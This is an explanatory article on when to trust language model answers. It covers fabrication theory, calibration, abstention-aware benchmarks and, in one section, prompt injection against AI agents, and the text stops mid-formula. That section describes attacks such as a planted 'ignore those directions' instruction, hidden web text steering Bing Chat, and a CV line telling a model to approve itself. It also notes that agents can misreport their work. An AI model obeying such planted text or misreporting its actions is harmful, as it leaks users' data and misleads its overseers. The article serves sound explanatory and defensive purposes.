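# When to trust language model answers, and how prompt injection and other failures put AI agents at risk

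## Terms and origins: fabrication, calibration, agents and prompt injection

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents and write software. The models state false things in the same even prose as true ones, so readers have to decide how far to rely on the output. The risk is greater when a developer connects a model to a mailbox, a web browser or a command line, because the model can then act on its mistakes, and an outsider who gets text into the model's input may be able to choose what it does.

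### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes the cycle. Software converts the input, or prompt, into tokens, the model generates new tokens one after another, and the software converts those back into text, often showing it on screen while the model is still running. Each new token depends on everything before it, called the context, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far and any part of the answer already generated. At every step the model computes a probability for each possible next token and the software draws one, so the same question can get different answers.

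The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, when its output is wrong. In a second stage, they reward outputs that people want and penalise others, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The first stage of training teaches fluency far better than fact. As OpenAI explained in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the training text has no true or false labels, so the model gets only examples of fluent language to imitate. Spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, and errors in them disappear as models grow, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. A sentence with the wrong date is as grammatical and as typical of biographical prose as one with the right date, so readers can infer almost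 nothing about the date's accuracy from how polished the answer is.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language. They note that human speakers also produce one word at a time, so the word-by-word method is not in itself to blame.

### Fabrication and abstention

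Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Each answer is a fabrication, a plausible but false statement that a model produces. Most researchers call this "hallucination", though Kalai and colleagues say the error has little in common with human perception. Neither word implies an intention to deceive.

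The prompt had allowed abstention, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know" instead of guessing. Abstentions can matter more than a model's headline accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and its later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. But o4-mini abstained on only 1% of the questions and was wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and was wrong on 26%. Of the questions each model answered, the newer one got about 46% right and the older one 24%. Most leaderboards rank models by accuracy alone, which rewards guessing. This is a large part of OpenAI's explanation for why models guess.

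### Confidence and calibration

A model can also state its confidence in an answer, meaning an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Researchers usually get this number by asking for it in the prompt, and the model produces it by the same process as the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model has learned how people express confidence, which differs from how often they are right when they do. The paper advocates a rival kind of model that works on numerical records, and its argument leaves open how informative the stated number is, which only measurement can settle.

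Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. One wrong answer at that confidence doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated, so testers collect many answers and group them by confidence. Here is an invented set of 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
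|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points too low |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% | none |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points too high |
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 20 points too high |

The model's average confidence was 80%, and 71 of its answers were right. Plotting the share of right answers against the stated confidence gives a reliability curve, a term used in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) and other work. Points on the diagonal show perfect calibration, points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. To calculate the expected calibration error, testers take the gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers in each confidence band, weight it by the band's share of all answers, and add the results: 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 points. If C is the stated confidence and Z = 1 means a right answer, perfect calibration means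 Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, and the error is the average distance between the two sides.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores don't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case. If the model had put 71% on all 100 answers, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could use the scores to pick out the 29 wrong answers. Researchers use the term "discrimination" for the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The model in the table discriminates only weakly. As its confidence rises from 60% to 95%, the share of right answers rises only from 65% to 75%.

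The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.223, but would have scored 0.206 by stating 71% confidence in every answer. The ten wrong answers at 95% account for two fifths of its total.

Real models are also overconfident at the top of the scale. On questions from prediction markets, the five models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) were wrong 15% to 32% of the time when they gave a confidence of 90% or more. Picking the most accurate model does not solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

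### Calibrated trust

People also have a calibration problem, which engineers studied in cockpits and factories long before chatbots. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, and an operator can trust a system without relying on it, for example when there is no time to switch it on.

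Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People misuse automation when they trust it too much. Lee and See describe pilots who did not take over even as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust leads people to reject useful automation, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

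Calibrated trust in a language model means relying on it as much as its reliability on the task warrants. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. The right level of trust can differ between tasks. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for trust that attaches to a particular function instead of the whole system. A person with specific trust might let a model shorten a letter unsupervised but check every citation it supplies.

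Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, apply this scheme to chatbots. They cite experiments in which people found fluent, well-structured output more trustworthy whether or not it was accurate. Fluency differs little between right and wrong answers, so it is a poor guide to accuracy. Stated confidence can also mislead careful readers. Anyone who took the 95% answers in the table at face value would have over-relied on them by 20 percentage points.

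### From wrong answers to wrong actions

Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools might be a browser, an email account or a command line. The model itself only generates text, including tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as open a page or run a command.

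Bolin follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Codex builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, the current working folder and, last, the user's request. The model responds with a tool call for the command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. With the file in its context, the model can request an edit, receive the result and request another. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call, such as a sentence saying that the diagram has been added.

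Developers can limit the loop. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, credentials and network addresses an agent can reach. An approval prompt is a request for the user to allow or refuse the next action.

In June 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the engineer Solomon Hykes's definition of an agent as a language model "wrecking its environment in a loop". This can happen when the model fabricates a detail, such as that nothing in a project uses a certain folder. In a chat, the user would read the false claim and might catch it, but an agent can delete the folder before anyone reads the claim. The error also stays in the context, where later steps build on it. The agent's final report can misdescribe the work, because it too is generated text.

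### Prompt injection

In Bolin's example, the model received the README in the same stream of text as the user's request, and it would have done so even if a stranger had written the file. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text in a model's input so that the model acts for the attacker.

The attack became widely known in September 2022, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter using GPT-3, an OpenAI model. One prompt asked for a translation from English to French. The text to translate was an instruction to ignore those directions and output "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 returned that phrase. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them, but the output was the same. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, described the examples on 12 September, classed them as a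 security exploit and proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Three days later a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and users soon got it to issue threats.

Willison (2025) credited the term "prompt injection" to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it on 13 May 2022. Preamble, a security company, reported in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it had privately disclosed the flaw on 3 May.

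In all these examples the attacker typed or posted the text to the model directly, which is called direct prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the conversation plants text in content that the model fetches later. The victim is typically an innocent user. They found that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user opened the chat beside that page. Emails and public code could carry instructions in the same way. They listed possible results including exfiltration (sending private data to the attacker), fraud, and messages that spread from one email assistant to the next. They attacked both real products and their own test applications, but their demonstrations were qualitative and showed only that the attacks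 could work, not how often.

Untrusted content is security writers' term for anything an agent reads that an outsider could have written, even if it doesn't look suspicious. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The risk grows when an agent that reads untrusted content also has private data and a way to communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta in *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts.

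People often confuse preventing prompt injection with content moderation. In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison distinguished between stopping a model from saying bad things and stopping an attacker from making it leak data or trigger tools.

### Who writes about these failures

Much of the knowledge about prompt injection comes from practitioners, the engineers and security researchers who find, explain and fix such failures in public. They publish on personal blogs, company engineering pages and social media more often than in academic papers. Willison, who co-created the web framework Django and takes sponsorship from readers, has published 163 blog posts tagged “prompt-injection”. Johann Rehberger, who also works independently, published a report a day in August 2025 on vulnerabilities in different AI tools.

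Vendors, the companies that sell models and agents, can see logs, failed attacks and internal designs that outsiders cannot, but they also want customers to keep using their products. They disclose some problems more fully than others. Several of Kalai's co-authors worked at OpenAI, and their paper prints a ChatGPT fabrication about Kalai's dissertation. Yet when OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch material had barely addressed prompt injection. By then, Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, had posted a fuller account on Twitter. Security firms, in contrast, can gain business when customers are alarmed, and David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

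Independent researchers are freer to embarrass a vendor, but they need an audience, and a successful attack makes a more interesting post than a failed one. If others can repeat an attack they publish, that is strong evidence that the flaw exists but weak evidence of how often it harms people.

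## Why models guess: the theory of fabricated answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026) that a model trained to imitate text will produce falsehoods even if the training text contains none. They say fabrication persists because developers pick models by their accuracy on tests that can award a point for a guess but not for "I don't know". The paper's ties to OpenAI matter little for the first claim, which rests on theorems that anyone can check. The second claim, about what developers reward, has weaker support, from a review of ten benchmarks and one experiment.

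### Generating text and checking it

A model that generates only valid text must in effect be able to distinguish valid text from invalid. Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a lower bound on a model's error rate.

They start with the set of all plausible texts, leaving out gibberish, and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. An error is any text with at least one falsehood in it. The training data are a sample of valid texts only. Next comes an imaginary test, called "Is-It-Valid". Half of its items come from the same source as the training data, and the other half are errors picked evenly at random. Any language model can sit this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The theorem relates the model's misclassification rate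 on the test, err_iiv, to the probability that it generates an error, err:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof deals separately with texts above and below the cutoff. Half the test consists of errors, all equally likely, so an error above the cutoff adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate. The model generates that error with probability greater than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.

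Below the cutoff, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Suppose these make up 10% of the training distribution. They are then 5% of the test, because only half the test comes from that distribution. A calibrated model also assigns about 10% of its probability to texts below the cutoff. The valid texts among them have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, since there are at most |V| of them and each has probability 1/|E| or less. The rest of the 10% is on errors, so the generative error rate is again about twice the misclassification rate.

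For example, suppose a model must state the birthday of someone who never appears in its training data, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half the test. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

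The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrower sense than before. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cutoff and the total the training distribution gives them. It doesn't measure the confidence a model states in words, and it is easy to bring to zero, as in the birthday example, where the model has a δ of zero but has learned no facts. Training on text pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave the texts above the cutoff too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities up or down together would reduce the training loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this first stage of training (pretraining) and less so after reinforcement learning.

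The theorem assumes nothing about the model's design. Its main restriction comes from the ratio |V|/|E|. When a question has many valid answers and few plausible wrong ones, the bound falls to zero or below and is uninformative. The theorem also assumes error-free training data, which is unrealistic, but false statements in the data should only raise the error rate.

### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the misclassification rate depends on how many of them the model never saw. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see new ones, and the share of sightings that are one-offs estimates the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model never saw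 about 20% of the birthdays it has to produce, and a pretrained model should fabricate at least that often. The model may well remember the birthdays that appear once, but their share provides an estimate of how many others it never saw.

The exact statement has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples that are one-offs, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 364 wrong dates, the second term takes off about half a percentage point. The third depends heavily on the amount of data. It is nearly 12 points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million, so a one-off share of 20% guarantees an error rate of just under 8% in the smaller dataset and about 18% in the larger one, before any allowance for miscalibration. The theorem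 also assumes that there is one way to write each fact and that no answer gives a clue to another.

The bound applies to any training method, so using a bigger model does not avoid it. Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not help either. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorises every fact it sees, answers "I don't know" exactly as often as that answer appears in the training data, and otherwise guesses. Its error rate is roughly the one-off share, which also shows that the bound is close to the best possible. The model copies how often people admit ignorance, but the facts those people didn't know are different from the ones it failed to learn.

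This gives readers a rough way to rank answers. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training data repeat it many times. A date from a single obituary, or a detail from the minutes of a town meeting, is much less likely to be right. But the bound is only a minimum error rate, and models also fabricate facts that appear widely on the web. Academic references are the clearest case. Authors, publishers and other papers repeat them constantly, yet fabricated references have been a prominent problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. They give letter counting as another example of a model poorly suited to its task. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out first, correctly answered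 1.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough to let them control how often each fact appeared. They trained the models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the share of one-off records rose from 0% to 100%, the share of fabricated records rose from about 0% to about 50%. That slope is half what perfect calibration would imply, but calibration also worsened as one-offs became more common, which the bound allows for. The researchers then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut fabrication by up to 40%. The reductions were significant in six of the eight configurations they tried, some of which used fine-tuned language models. This is good evidence that one-off facts and calibration affect fabrication as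 the theory predicts, but it does not establish a fabrication rate for a commercial model. The journal's reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who had proved the original theorem.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to stop them asserting falsehoods, and many techniques reduce fabrication. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against these techniques.

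Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If the test counts only right answers, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. A guessed birthday has a 1/365 chance of being right, which still earns points over thousands of such questions. A model that abstains on questions it can't answer reliably will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

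Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks that feature in prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even its instructions could give an abstention 3 or 4 points and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6. OpenAI's article on the research acknowledges that tests do not directly cause fabrication. They contribute indirectly, because developers choose data, designs and training methods that raise the scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 paper, extends the argument to reward models, the programs that score answers during later training. If these favour answers that seem confident and fluent, training itself encourages guessing.

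No one knows how much of the remaining fabrication comes from this pressure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute fabrication to both missing knowledge and bad incentives, but ran no experiment to separate the two. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve about equally little in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

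### Stating the penalty in the question

An obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. Guessing therefore beats abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which Kalai and colleagues call the correctness threshold, t.

| Penalty L | Threshold t = L/(1 + L) | Average score for answering when 80% likely to be right |
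|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

The preprint misprints the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2. An equivalent rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for abstaining, where t is the threshold. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Even a small penalty for errors can reverse a ranking. When Kalai and colleagues reran the SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini with the more cautious GPT-5-mini, o4-mini again had higher accuracy, but any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy without that instruction came from abstaining.

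The theory of penalizing wrong answers goes back at least to C. K. Chow's work in 1970, and the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that testers should state the scoring rule in the question itself (an "open rubric"), and should do so in the mainstream benchmarks instead of creating another test of fabrication. If the rule is stated, the same model can guess in an exam and hold back when errors would do serious harm, instead of having to settle on one level of caution for every purpose.

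In their case study, they asked whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a technique that reduces fabrication. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026. The technique was a consistency check, in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it said "I don't know". Each pair of scores in the table shows the model alone and then with the check.

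| Model | No rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the check reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would leave it out. When the scoring rule was stated, every score rose, but the small gains at zero penalty came from a different technique. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so the researchers replaced the check there with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers.

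At the higher stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered far too often.

The experiment supports only the claim that open rubrics would make at least one technique for reducing fabrication score well on a leaderboard. Nobody retrained a model to optimise for the new scoring, so it is still unknown how much doing so would reduce fabrication.

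### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Some earlier theory suggested that fabrication is inevitable. In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli used computability theory to prove that every language model must fail on some inputs. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati accepted the proof but found it too broad to explain particular errors, since models also fabricate in response to simple requests. Also in 2024, Kalai and Vempala published the first version of the one-off theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

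The title is accurate, but the condition in it matters. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues say that fabrication is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Their counterexample is a program that uses a calculator and a database of answers, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never fabricates. By the theorem, a language model that never erred would have to be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, and nothing prevents later training from making it so. In a talk on Kalai and colleagues' work, Vempala said that this training could in principle reduce fabrication to zero. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the 2024 theorem, shows that extra training data alone cannot eliminate fabrication once a model produces statements that were not in its data.

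A model can avoid all fabrication by always abstaining, but to be useful it must abstain only on the right questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot do this because it must always produce a continuation. They also argue that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, so a low probability indicates an unusual phrase rather than ignorance. In their view, better scoring might reduce the number of guesses, but the model would still be unable to determine when to abstain. They propose an external program, the Licensing Oracle, that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces an abstention if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

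The claim that a model cannot withhold an answer is weak, because "I don't know" is itself a continuation. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that models can learn to produce it, but say it would be just another pattern. The important question is then whether the model produces it when it doesn't know the answer, and this can be measured. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) grouped the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B by the model's confidence and found that error rates fell almost in a straight line as confidence rose (a correlation of −0.97). When Gemma was given no threshold for answering, confidence still predicted when it abstained, though it kept answering until confidence fell below about 39%. A transformer can therefore have a usable signal of its own ignorance, even if it still answers when its confidence is too low.

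Ackermann and Emanuilov make a stronger case when they recommend external checks, but these can only verify claims that the store of facts covers. Search is a less strict form of external check. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) accepts that retrieval substantially reduces fabrication, but notes that models can still misread what they retrieve or fail to resolve conflicts between sources. Accuracy-only scoring also still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

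### Whether changed scoring would be enough

An open rubric is only useful if models act on it, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that several frontier models almost never abstained, even when the stated penalties were so extreme that frequent abstention was the best policy. This result is worse than the case study's, where models at least moved in the right direction.

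In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models using Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, and without it, the stricter threshold made the models abstain slightly less. Even when Moon told them how likely a given answer was to be right, the threshold barely affected whether they abstained. So a high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is weighing its chances of being right.

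OpenAI had suggested that small models might more easily recognize the limits of their knowledge, since a model that has not learned Māori can simply say so. Moon's results show that recognizing these limits is not enough if the model does not apply the threshold. Larger models may do better, as one with 32 billion parameters scored higher under the same rule than it would have by always abstaining.

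Moon also fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold it had not seen in training. Asking the model to reply in a few words raised its answer rate at a 75% threshold from 1% to over 93%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, whose score at a threshold it had not seen rose from below that of constant abstention to above it.

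Another option is to take the decision of whether to answer away from the model. Moon asked the models whether their answers were correct, converted the responses into probabilities using questions with known answers, and had ordinary software withhold any answer whose probability was below a threshold. Fewer answers passed as the threshold rose, with 46% let through at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when the conversion was based on one set of trivia questions and applied to answers from another, the result at 75% was worse than never answering.

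So a user who types "answer only if you are 90% sure" has little reason to believe that the model will apply that figure. This does not refute Kalai and colleagues, who propose changing what developers optimise for rather than relying on a sentence in a prompt.

Other critics worry about how users would react. Wei Xing, writing in The Conversation, estimated from the preprint's data that a model following the proposal might say "I don't know" to about a third of questions, and predicted that people used to confident answers would soon abandon it. Erik Velldal of the University of Oslo disagreed in Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, saying that people want clear answers but not wrong ones, though a model that refuses too often is not much use. Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist quoted in UC Irvine's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025),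 thinks that GPT does not say "I don't know" often enough. These are opinions about what users want. Open rubrics partly address the objection, because a user who wants a best guess can ask for one. But few people state a threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues admit, so developers would still have to choose a default.

Velldal also doubts that the remedy would work for essays and research summaries, and the theory is less useful for these. Under the theory, a response is an error if any part of it is false. Suppose a biography makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that all are true is 36%, so even with a penalty of 1 the model should decline to write it. A sensible author would leave out the doubtful claims or mark them as uncertain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining doesn't account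 for this kind of hedging. Their case study also used only short factual questions.

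## Testing models: how often answers are wrong and how well confidence predicts it

Most leaderboards reward guessing, so a high score can hide many wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, deducts points for errors in its test of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It also reports how often a model that doesn't give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of, for example, declining to answer.

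### A benchmark that penalises errors

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the first version of the test, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Artificial Analysis says a language model agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis asks each model 3,000 questions, once each, and the model must answer in its own words without search or other tools.

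Some of the questions are public, so developers could train their models on them. If many had, models would score higher on the public questions than on the private ones. Across 86 models, public scores were on average 0.2 points lower.

A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention earns nothing. The net score is the average multiplied by 100, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate has a different denominator, which contains only the questions the model did not get right:

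hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, are not among the leaders listed in the published rankings. Scores have risen a lot since the launch in November 2025, when the best models scored only slightly above zero and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

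### How the hallucination rate misleads

In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 61.6% and a hallucination rate of 49.8%. These rates do not mean that 70% of Fable's answers are wrong or that Astra's answers are much more reliable.

Suppose each model faces 1,000 questions and gives no partial answers. Fable gets 684 right. Of the other 316, it gets 221 (70%) wrong and abstains on 95, so it is right on 75.6% of its 905 attempts. Astra gets 616 right and 191 wrong and abstains on 193, so it is right on 76.3% of its 807 attempts. With 3,000 questions, a gap that small could easily be chance.

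These inputs fit Artificial Analysis's own numbers. Fable's 684 right answers minus its 221 wrong ones give a net score of 46, which matches the published figure. Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra on the older version of the test, down from 92% before that release.

The same arithmetic gives Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11%. If a is the accuracy, then a − 0.11(1 − a) = 0.54, so a is about 59%.

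| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 70% | 46 | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 19% | 19% | 50% | 42 | 76% |

(The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Fable gives the most correct answers, but there is much better reason to believe an answer from Carbon.

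The hallucination rate is misleading because its denominator shrinks as a model gets more questions right. A model that answered all 1,000 questions and got 990 right would have a rate of 100%, because it got the other ten wrong. A model with 100 right answers, 450 wrong ones and 450 abstentions would have a rate of 50%, although 82% of its answers were wrong. A program that always abstained would have a perfect rate of 0%. On the older version of the test, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which ranked far below the top models for accuracy.

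The hallucination rate therefore describes what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, and is best read alongside accuracy. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, accuracy on the older version of the benchmark rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, while the net score stayed level. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones. In effect, the newer model replaced 36 abstentions with guesses that were right half the time, which leaves the score unchanged if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds.

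In the same test, Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of questions, but its right and wrong answers add up to 91%. The remaining attempts were presumably partial answers. Including them lowers the share of attempts it got right from 74% to 72%.

The net score also assumes that one error cancels out one right answer. With no penalty for errors, Fable leads the three models in the table. If each error subtracts 3 points, Carbon scores about 45, Astra 4 and Fable 2. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate, which puts Astra slightly ahead of Fable. Readers who know the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can calculate a score using weights that suit their own needs.

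### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A figure such as 76% applies to all of a model's answers together. A reader needs a confidence score for each answer to decide which ones to doubt, and testers need to measure how well those scores predict wrong answers.

For the invented set of 100 answers in the first section, the expected calibration error was 11 points and the Brier score was 0.223. The Brier score can be broken down to show where the problem lies:

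Brier score = m(1 − m) + Σ w(c − a)² − Σ w(a − m)²

Here m is the share of all answers that were right. For each confidence band, w is the band's share of all answers, c is the stated confidence and a is the share of the band's answers that were right.

- The first term depends only on how often the model is right: 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.206.
- The second is the cost of poor calibration: 0.2 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.20² = 0.0185.
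- The third is the credit for discrimination: 0.2 × 0.06² + 0.2 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.04² = 0.0014.

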